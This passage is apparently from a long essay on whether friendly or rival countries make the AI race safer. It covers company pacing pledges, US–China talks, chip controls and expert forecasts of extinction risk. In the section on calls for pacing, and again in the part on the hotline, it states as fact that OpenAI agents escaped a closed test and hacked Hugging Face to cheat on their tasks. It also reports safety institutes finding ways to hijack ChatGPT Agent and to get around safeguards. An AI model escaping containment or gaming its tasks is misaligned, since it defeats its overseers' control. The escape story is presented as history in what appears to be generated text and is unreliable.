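Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) applies the episode to superintelligence and suggests that partial, targeted measures may be easier to achieve than a monopoly. Later history gives this some support. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have done so, which *The IAEA Solution* attributes partly to the technology-sharing bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

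### Where the comparison with AI fails

Roosevelt and Churchill could merge their atomic programmes by signing a document because governments owned those programmes. Companies lead in AI, so friendly governments would have to gain control of them before they could merge AI development in the same way.

AI is also much easier to copy. Scientific work was only 8 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost, and most of the money went on making uranium and plutonium. Soviet spies could steal the science, but the Soviet Union still had to build the factories. Stafford and colleagues note that someone who steals the code of a cyberweapon has stolen the weapon itself. A thief who stole a trained AI system would need chips to run it but would not have to repeat the training. Ord estimates that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, important ideas would leak within about two months to two years.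 The American lead in AI falls within that range, so a bloc that put off safety work until the end might no longer have a lead by then.

The most important difference for extinction risk is that an AI system may act on its own. A bomb does nothing until somebody sets it off, so its owners can store it safely while they argue about what to do. Physicists also understood the relevant forces well enough to calculate whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but no comparable calculation can show whether a superintelligence would pursue the goals its developers intended. And people had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima before they negotiated over it, whereas loss of control over AI might give no such warning.

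Finally, a single case cannot show how often allied projects end well. *International Control of Powerful Technology* treats the whole period as one observation, so it looks for lessons more in how people made decisions than in the outcome. The laws of physics made it impossible for the Trinity test to ignite the atmosphere, and the result would have been the same if nobody had checked.

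## What companies and governments have done

Governments ran the atomic bomb projects, but companies are building the most powerful AI, and the closest race is between companies in the same country. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. No American company fears that another will conquer its country or impose a foreign dictatorship. They obey the same laws, and their staff and owners mostly live in the same places. They are racing anyway, so good relations between states are not enough to prevent an AI race.

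AI companies race because so much money depends on being ahead. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly raising at least $30 billion at a value of about $1.4 trillion. In the same prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The race models would describe enmity between the companies as high because losing would cost them so much, even though they are not enemies in the ordinary sense.

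### The calls for pacing

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies called for pacing in an open letter, and their employers followed in September. Martin gives three reasons for the change in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. During the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a closed test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their tasks. Anthropic had reported that users in several countries had tried to use its model Claude for research that could help build biological weapons. A growing number of scientists, including some at the companies, were also publicly warning of disaster.

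Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in the middle of the month. He later summarised its three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026):

- Companies should admit outside evaluators and give them roughly the access that employees have.
- Democratic governments and the industry should together govern the pace of AI.
- The United States should seek coordination with China on AI safety but keep its export controls.

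Within 24 hours, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him that AI development should slow down. *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026) reported the calls by 12 September.

Martin thinks the companies see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other will not take advantage. But a company that would slow down given that assurance is in a trust dilemma instead. If Martin is right about what the companies want, they need a way to check on each other more than they need punishments.

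The stock market creates pressure against slowing down, since AI shares fell after the announcements. Martin cites a projection that spending on AI infrastructure could reach 2.5 percent of American GDP in 2027. A slowdown could therefore hurt the whole economy, which gives the government a reason to dislike it too. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, also found the agreement between the companies remarkable but saw continuing pressure from elsewhere to move fast.

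*Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) offers a less flattering explanation. Companies could have commercial reasons to want a slower race, because spending billions to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. This would make their statements weaker evidence of concern about extinction. It would also make a slowdown easier to sustain, since a company that saves money by slowing down has less reason to cheat.

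### What the companies did next

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though President Trump called it "morally binding". Basu sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

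OpenAI's actions that day show how much a company's conduct can differ from its statements. Its head, Sam Altman, said it would postpone selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". But it also launched products meant to make AI more persistent, capable and independent. While Altman was on stage, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

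The promise of outside evaluators may matter most, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing can collapse when progress is hidden. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators. But evaluators can reassure a competitor only if the competitor learns what they find, and a company may let them judge its safety practices without letting them disclose how advanced its newest system is.

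### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. He said the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and better protection for the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

*Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how long this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose model suggests a median of only two to three days, partly because Anthropic did not stop its other research and development. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, but even five times that figure would be only about two weeks.

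Anthropic also said it would experiment with a waiting period. For 14 days after it develops a new frontier model, it will not use that model for capabilities research. Amodei suggests the law should require 60 to 90 days. The table gives Lifland's median estimates for both waiting periods, assuming developers kept to the rule throughout the time in which AI takes over AI research.

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
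|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

By this measure, a short wait for every model has a larger effect than a single longer delay. It slows the process by which each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, and the lost time adds up over several generations. Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain.

Besides the number of days gained, the delay can be judged against Anthropic's stated purpose of making its next model safer and harder to steal. According to a comment under StanislavKrym's post, the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. This could be worthwhile even if competitors carry on as before. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the delay cuts Anthropic's chance of being first to superintelligence from 35 to 33 percent, and the two points go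 to a competitor whose AI is 5 percentage points more likely to cause extinction. The shift adds 0.1 points to the total risk. For the delay to still lower the total, the six weeks' work would only have to make Anthropic's own AI at least about 0.3 points less likely to cause extinction.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether it achieved that, or whether it would have delayed the training anyway for commercial or technical reasons. But it did give up time in a close race, so its decision is better evidence of willingness to slow down than the September statements.

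### Why the companies' restraint depends on China

Amodei still opposes a full pause. He gives several reasons, including the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely, but the first is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He therefore thinks China's hostility limits how long American companies should wait. If China were as friendly as Britain, he would have one fewer reason to oppose a pause, though he might still oppose it for the others.

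Amodei thinks the right choices could make the risks "very small", and he says little about needing China's help. Lifland disagrees with him about how much time this would take, expecting it to require many years of slower development, far more than the American lead over China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

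Lifland would rather have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing. The plan depends heavily on being able to tell whether China is determined to race.

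### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a race to superintelligence is mostly American. Rendall and colleagues draw on his work and give examples of the story taking hold in the United States. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote of the need to speed up American innovation and slow down "geopolitical rivals". American companies have an interest in telling this story because it gives them an argument against being regulated.

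*America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Greminger, 2026) reports that President Xi Jinping called for measures to prevent AI risks on 16 July. China's main AI policy of recent years, the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, aims to spread AI through industry, science and public services, which doesn't require the world's most powerful model. In 2025, Chinese regulators also discouraged companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that the United States was willing to sell them, which a government that wanted superintelligence as soon as possible probably would not have done.

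Other evidence suggests that China is trying to build AGI. DeepSeek has said since its early days that AGI is its aim. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and superintelligence the eventual goal. Chinese companies have also stayed within a year of the frontier despite having fewer advanced chips, which would be hard to do without trying. Xi gives up nothing by calling for safety, since China is behind and has good reason to urge caution on the United States.

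Much of this evidence fits together if Chinese companies and the Chinese government have different aims. Several of the companies want to build superintelligence, as several American ones do, while the government seems more interested in the economic uses of AI and in not depending on foreign chips. The government could change its mind quickly. It may also be holding back only because it lacks the hardware for an all-out effort, which outsiders would find hard to distinguish from a lack of interest. A state project that gathered the country's scarce chips in one place, at the expense of ordinary users, would be better evidence of an all-out effort.

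So far, there is better evidence that Chinese companies are racing than that the Chinese government is. This is a reason for Americans to be careful about starting a race between governments, though it doesn't suggest that Chinese companies would stop if American ones did.

### American policy on winning, chips and copying

The American government talks openly about winning the AI race. In July 2026, Trump said that "America's goal must be to dominate the future" and that whoever wins the race "is probably going to win, period". Rendall and colleagues quote a shorter version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

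American policy on chips has been less consistent than these slogans. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Leaders who truly believed that losing the race would be a national catastrophe would be unlikely to sell China chips that could help it win. The decision makes more sense if they saw AI largely as a contest for markets, in which the US benefits if China depends on American hardware.

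The government then tightened its controls. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule on chips in foreign data centres, which Chinese companies could use remotely without importing them. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes the aim as restricting remote access to advanced chips and servers. According to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026), the administration was divided over chip sales, and officials were preparing for China to retaliate.

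Controls like these can lengthen a lead without making anyone at home hurry, which is why Amodei wants them alongside talks with China. They also show China that the United States wants it to stay behind. So far the controls and the talks have coexisted. Trump's meeting with Xi went ahead three days after the November rule came out.

A dispute over copying AI models has been harder to keep within trade policy. The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) that on 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models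 to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials had defended it in July as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had closed much of the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

This disagreement affects how long American companies could pause before China caught up. If Chinese companies mostly learn from American models, they will slow down when the Americans do, because they will have nothing new to copy. A seven-month lead could then allow a pause of much longer than seven months. If they depend mainly on their own research, they will keep advancing at nearly the same speed, and the lead will be gone in about seven months. American officials who blame distillation for China's progress are therefore, perhaps unintentionally, giving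 a reason to think that the United States could slow down and stay ahead.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. Their main agreement on AI, reached in Washington in September, was to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the agreement and that the summit produced few other breakthroughs. The two leaders also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) adds that they agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which Trump soon afterwards ordered his government to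 use in place of "AI".

A hotline could lower the risk of war, though it does not slow anyone's AI development. An AI system that has escaped its developer may look like a weapon. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might have taken it for an American attack. A quick call could help prevent retaliation, as long as the Chinese side believed it. Either country could also use the hotline to warn the other that a dangerous system had escaped, and both would want that warning even if they distrusted each other.

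Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November was friendly but produced little of substance. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a hug at the aircraft steps and Trump's praise for "my friend" Xi. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control, and that Trump called for cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails". Xinhua does not mention one, though the Chinese government would have had every reason to announce it. At the regional summit in the same city, Trump opposed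 global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Friendship between two leaders differs from the friendship between countries that the race models describe. Each country would still lose a great deal if the other reached superintelligence first, and Trump's reassurance that "we are never going to have a problem" was conditional on him and Xi remaining in charge. Good relations between leaders can still help, because they make it easier to set up arrangements, such as the hotline, that might outlast both men. George Chen, a consultant whom Ng interviewed, expects the two sides to start with easier subjects such as farm trade and build trust from there. That may be sensible, but it is slow compared with AI development.

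### What friendly countries have agreed

Friendly countries have been more willing to sign declarations. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) describes the opening of the United Nations General Assembly in September. A UN-backed scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". On the same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Altman and Amodei then told the Security Council that the world needed common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

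The most specific agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

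The Paris Call and the American agreement with China are surprisingly alike:

| | US–China channel | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Two rivals, home to nearly all frontier developers | Six countries on good terms, none with a developer at the front |
| Companies | None | Ten, including OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Warnings about incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Outside testing of models | Not part of it | "Where appropriate" |
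| Limits on the speed or danger of AI development | None | None |

Friendly countries agreed to somewhat more than rival countries did, mainly on testing, and included companies in their agreement. The two groups made similar promises about incidents, but the rivals' promises may matter more because the two governments that made them have power over the leading AI companies.

Friendship between governments may still make a considerable difference. The countries that signed in Paris had little AI development of their own to restrain, so signing required little of them. The United States had the most to restrain and stayed out, although most of the world's willing signatories are its friends. The contrast between the two agreements therefore partly reflects which countries have a frontier industry, and it cannot isolate the effect of how well their governments get on. Measuring that effect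 would require comparing 2026 with a version of the same year in which China was friendlier, or Britain had its own rival to OpenAI. The attack on Hugging Face, which came shortly before most of these statements and agreements, may also have frightened both friends and rivals into talking.

Friendly countries could do more than sign declarations. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a research and campaign group, wants every country to license AI developers and bar from its market any company that cannot meet basic safety requirements. This would give even countries without a frontier developer some power over American companies, which need foreign customers to justify their enormous valuations. A country that acted alone might lose access to the best models, but a large group of allies would be harder to ignore. The group would also hold every company to the same rules, so none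 would lose ground to a competitor by complying. However, Washington might treat this as an attack on American industry and become less friendly.

Guterres went further on 23 November and asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A framework could set deadlines for the Paris signatories' promises, which have none. But it would need the United States to join, and Trump had spoken against global rules in Shenzhen four days earlier.

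### How allied safety institutes work together

Friendly states have worked together most closely on testing AI models. The American and British governments each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023, and in April 2024 they agreed to work together. In late 2024, the two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them. A wider network of institutes, whose members included Japan, Canada and South Korea but not China, held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024.

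This work has changed some products. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that the American institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had found a way for attackers to take control of ChatGPT Agent, and that OpenAI had fixed the flaw within one business day. The British institute had reported more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's defences against biological misuse. Anthropic said that both institutes had found ways around its safeguards and that it had redesigned some of those safeguards as a result.

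Finding such flaws reduces the risk of misuse, including the kind that worries people most, an engineered pandemic. Friendly countries can do this together much more easily than rivals can. An American company would be unlikely to give Chinese officials early access to its newest model to look for weaknesses, because they might keep what they found to themselves. Britain has no frontier company of its own but has contributed expertise that the American companies use, which suggests that an ally can help with AI safety without becoming another competitor.

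The institutes have less influence over the risk of losing control of AI. They test models that companies have already built, and the companies take part by choice. Neither institute can order a company to delay a model or abandon a training run. A British tester who found an American system dangerous could warn the developer and both governments, but only the company or the US government could decide to stop, and the US government has so far preferred to let companies regulate themselves.

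## What experts, forecasters and the public expect

Surveys have produced many estimates of how likely AI is to kill everyone, but published estimates do not separate friendly developers from hostile ones. Researchers do not seem to have asked survey respondents whether the risk would be lower if friendly countries built the most powerful AI. The closest evidence comes from forecasts about an arms race, fast and slow progress, and an agreement between the United States and China.

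### A forecast about an arms race

For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues asked 24 people, mostly experts on AI and existential risk, which events would most change their estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Extinction here means that the world's population falls below 5,000, with AI as a direct cause.

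One of the questions describes an AI arms race with no clear winner. The answer is yes if either of these things happens by 2030:

- **A race between states:** the American and Chinese governments each spend at least 0.5 percent of GDP on AI research over some two-year period, joint American and Chinese AI papers become at most half as common as in 2022, and the smaller of the two economies is at least 70 percent of the size of the larger.
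- **A race between companies:** private investment in AI reaches 0.5 percent of the world's output, and the second most valuable technology company is worth at least 70 percent as much as the first.

Participants estimated the chance of extinction overall and the chance if the arms race happens. The relative risk is the second estimate divided by the first. It averaged 1.0 among eight superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting near-future events, so on average they thought an arms race would make no difference. Among four experts on AI risk, it averaged 1.1. Both groups put the chance of the arms race at a little under 40 percent, so the experts' average implies that extinction is about a sixth more likely with an arms race than without one.

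This effect is much smaller than most race models predict, but it is weak evidence against them because it comes from only four experts. The question also mixes races between companies with races between countries, so the answer could be yes because American companies were competing with each other while governments got on well. It could be no because one country dominates or investment has collapsed, neither of which requires countries to be friendly.

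Small changes in tiny probabilities are also hard to measure. The superforecasters' average estimate of extinction risk was 0.25 percent. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent and thinks an arms race would raise it by a tenth should answer 0.11 percent, but many people would probably write 0.1 again, which counts as no effect.

The answers were not very stable either. The superforecasters considered most of the questions twice, first for about a minute each and then, two months later, for about 20 minutes each. For events up to 2030, their first and second ratings of how informative each question was had a correlation of only 0.03. In a later survey, their average estimate of the risk of extinction was 0.94 percent, after two of them had raised their estimates, one from 1 to 4.2 percent.

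Another of the 75 questions, about low cooperation between the United States and China by 2050, is closer to the subject. The team defined low cooperation as few joint AI papers plus at least one other sign, such as a decade of chip export restrictions or a treaty on powerful AI that excludes China. This question was not among the 15 that participants considered at length.

### Estimates of the overall risk

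Estimates of the total danger vary widely, depending on whom researchers ask and what they count as a disaster. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) surveyed 111 national security professionals, many of whom had worked for the US government. *Forecasting AI Futures* is a set of questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting website. The table compares these two sources with a large survey of AI researchers, a forecasting tournament that reported its results in 2023, and a survey at a small meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk.

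| Who answered | What they estimated | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or permanent disempowerment about as bad | 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
| AI experts in the tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |
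| Metaculus forecasters | Extinction within five years of AGI | 2% |
| National security professionals, 2026 | AI kills at least 10 million people by 2050 | 40% of them said at least 5% |

Ten million people are about one in 800 of the world's population, so the last row covers a disaster far smaller than extinction. Disempowerment can leave everyone alive. One of the safety leaders put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but thought there was a significant chance that people would permanently lose power.

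Self-selection probably explains much of the difference between groups. People who already think AI is very dangerous are more likely to become leaders in AI safety, and people who think it is harmless are unlikely to attend a meeting about human extinction. McCaslin and colleagues chose their two groups partly for their views, so the gap between them is weak evidence of how divided experts are in general.

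In September 2026, such estimates reached a wider audience. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has said 10 to 20 percent, and Elon Musk as much as 20 percent. Paul Christiano, a researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board, expects people to permanently lose control if they build superintelligence "without more robust alignment". Neither the figures nor Christiano's warning depends on which country builds the AI.

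There is some evidence that coordination affects these judgements. In 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics debated the risk of an existential catastrophe for eight weeks. Their views barely converged. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the response of governments and the public as a reason. One went from 60 to 30 percent, partly because a coordinated slowdown had come to seem more likely. That is a far larger change than the arms-race question produced, but these participants were reacting to public concern and the prospect of regulation, not to better relations between countries.

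*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes the more basic objection that extinction by AI has no comparable set of past cases. Insurers, by contrast, can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. The lack of past cases is a good reason to distrust the exact figures, but less of a reason to distrust comparisons. Someone who cannot say whether the risk is 1 or 20 percent may still have good reasons to think that a particular change would lower it.

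### Fast progress as a stand-in for racing

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a larger difference between scenarios. In May and June 2026, the institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the world's population dies within five years. They answered for two versions of the future. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. These are the median answers:

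| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the panel's forecasts, rapid progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely by 2050 or 2100. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel said that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Racing to develop AI could do harm in the same way.

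But speed is only an indirect measure of racing. AI could improve quickly because the technical problems are easy, or because friendly countries pool their chips. Hostile countries could slow each other down with export controls or sabotage. Racing developers can also add danger without gaining much speed, for example by neglecting security. The two scenarios also differ in how capable AI becomes, so part of the gap reflects the danger of more powerful systems, regardless of relations between the countries that build them.

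Even if the whole fivefold difference were due to speed, the effect of hostility would be much smaller, because hostility would make rapid progress more likely but not certain. Suppose the chance of rapid progress is 30 percent among friends and 50 percent among rivals. On the panel's figures for 2100, the risk is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 percent among friends and 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 percent among rivals. In this example, hostility raises the risk by about a third. The effect would be larger if hostility also led to carelessness or war.

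The same panel's forecasts give reason to doubt that today's friendly countries will stay friendly. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees roughly a 25 percent chance that two of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. Five of those eight (the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and Canada) are among the nine founders in Forethought's plan for an allied project. A treaty for such a project would need to cover what happens if a member that holds part of the key to the AI, or a switch for its data centres, stops being a democracy.

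### What foreign policy experts expect

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked a different group what governments would do. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (Brandt and Segal) reports 362 responses, 237 of them complete, collected between April and June 2026. More than 80 percent of respondents expected international rules on AI in 2035 to be closer to complete fragmentation than to a common system with enforcement.

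CFR also asked who would most likely have driven a binding international framework if one emerged. The survey questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, listed answers including the United States and its close partners, the European Union, and an agreement between the United States and China. More respondents chose the agreement with China than any other answer, so many foreign policy experts seem to think that friendly countries could not easily set the rules without China. CFR asked respondents to assume that a framework had emerged, though, so their answers do not mean that they expect one.

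Forty-six percent of respondents expected frontier AI to remain in the hands of a few developers through 2035, while 54 percent expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups by then. If the majority is right, an agreement between Washington and Beijing would leave out many developers. Respondents aged 35 to 49 were more likely to expect concentration (61 percent) than those aged 65 or over (32 percent).

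More than 70 percent of the experts surveyed thought a serious AI accident would make international rules more coherent, and a similar share said the same of a binding treaty, while 53 percent thought a conflict between the United States and China would fragment the rules further. Respondents rated the effect of each event separately, assuming it happened. They were not asked which event was most likely to trigger change, although Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, write that respondents considered an accident the most likely trigger.

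Governments could come closer together after an AI accident and still agree on common rules that are too weak. On Metaculus, forecasters gave a 78 percent chance that the policy response would be insufficient if AI killed more than a million people before 2050.

CFR recruited respondents from its own members and partner institutes, and 84 percent of those who gave a location were in North America. The results are a reasonable guide to what this community expects, but not to opinion in China, whose government would have to accept the agreement. Only 39 percent of respondents rated their familiarity with technical AI at four or five out of five, compared with 73 percent for international relations.

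The national security professionals were more worried about conflict. In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, 54 percent expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China. Half were concerned about integrating AI into the systems that control nuclear weapons, and 72 percent supported confidence-building measures for AI in this area. They worried mainly about false warnings and people trusting machines too readily under time pressure. Such mistakes are most dangerous between states that already expect an attack, so friendship between states could reduce the danger even if it did not slow AI development. But the survey did not measure how much respondents expected the risk to rise, or whether they thought a war would kill everyone.

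### How people respond to talk of a race

Some researchers have tested how talk of a race affects opinion, whereas Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment tested how people behave in one. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, told Americans that an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some of them then read one of three messages:

- The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a national security official.
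- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

All respondents then rated their agreement with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this made the race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, so people who favoured one policy were hardly less likely to favour the other.

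The message with Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent. The other two messages had little effect, although Hawking's described the same danger, so the wording or the speaker may have mattered more than the argument. No message noticeably increased support for cooperation, so frightening people about a race may reduce their support for weapons without making them more willing to work with a rival.

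Americans have heard far more about AI since the study was done. Brandt and Segal cite a March 2026 survey in which 74 percent of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. But supporting regulation at home does not necessarily mean accepting a smaller lead over China, which is the trade-off that Zhang and Dafoe described. The public is less pessimistic than experts on some questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the public's median estimate was a 35 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median was 62 percent among experts and 70 percent among superforecasters.

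An online experiment with 42 members of a chat group linked to the forum LessWrong tested whether thinking about a conflict changes how likely people think cooperation is. About half first imagined being the US president and learning that China had an AI that was rapidly improving itself and would soon control the Chinese military. They had to decide whether to order an immediate strike. All participants then estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the US and China in the next 100 years.

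| Form of cooperation | Without the scenario | After the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| An agreement not to use AI to develop biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A robust mutual pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research moved into a jointly monitored project | 13% | 20% |

All four estimates were higher in the group that read the scenario, but the evidence is weak. With about 21 people in each group, one or two unusually hopeful participants could produce a difference of five points. A simple test of all four results together gave a p-value of 0.040, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. The same people answered all four questions, so a test that treated their answers as independent would overstate the evidence.

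The participants were also estimating what governments would do, which is different from supporting cooperation or being ready to offer it. Of those who read the scenario, 38 percent authorised the strike. A scare like this could push real leaders towards an agreement or towards war, and the experiment cannot show which is more likely.

### Why a conditional forecast can mislead

Separate forecasts of extinction and cooperation do not show how the two are related. Metaculus forecasters gave a 2 percent chance of extinction within five years of AGI and, in another question, a 50 percent chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty to control or monitor AI development before 2040. Those forecasts are consistent with a 2 percent risk whether or not there is a treaty, but also with zero risk with a treaty and a 4 percent risk without one.

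Asking for the risk on the assumption that states cooperate would settle that, but it would not show how cooperation affects the risk, because cooperation may be more common in futures that are safer or more dangerous for other reasons. Suppose that in half of all possible futures, AI is easy to control and the risk of extinction without cooperation is 2 percent. In the other, more dangerous half, that risk is 18 percent. The table shows two cases in which a forecaster gets every probability right.

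| | Cooperation is easier when AI is safer | Cooperation follows a fright |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of cooperation in safer futures | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of cooperation in more dangerous futures | 20% | 90% |
| True effect of cooperation on the risk | None | Halves it |
| Forecast of extinction if states cooperate | 5.2% | 8.2% |
| Forecast of extinction if they do not | 14.8% | 3.6% |

In the first case, cooperation has no effect on the risk but appears to cut it by almost two-thirds, because states cooperate mostly in futures that were already safe. They may do so because less is at stake when AI is easy to control. In the second case, cooperation halves the risk in every future but appears to more than double it, because states cooperate mainly after an accident has shown how dangerous their AI is.

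An AI disaster could lead countries to cooperate. One expert whom McCaslin and colleagues interviewed proposed a question about a major disaster that leads the United States, China and other countries to coordinate closely, and most of CFR's respondents expected an accident to bring countries' rules closer together. But countries also find it easier to cooperate when they already trust each other and feel no pressure to hurry.

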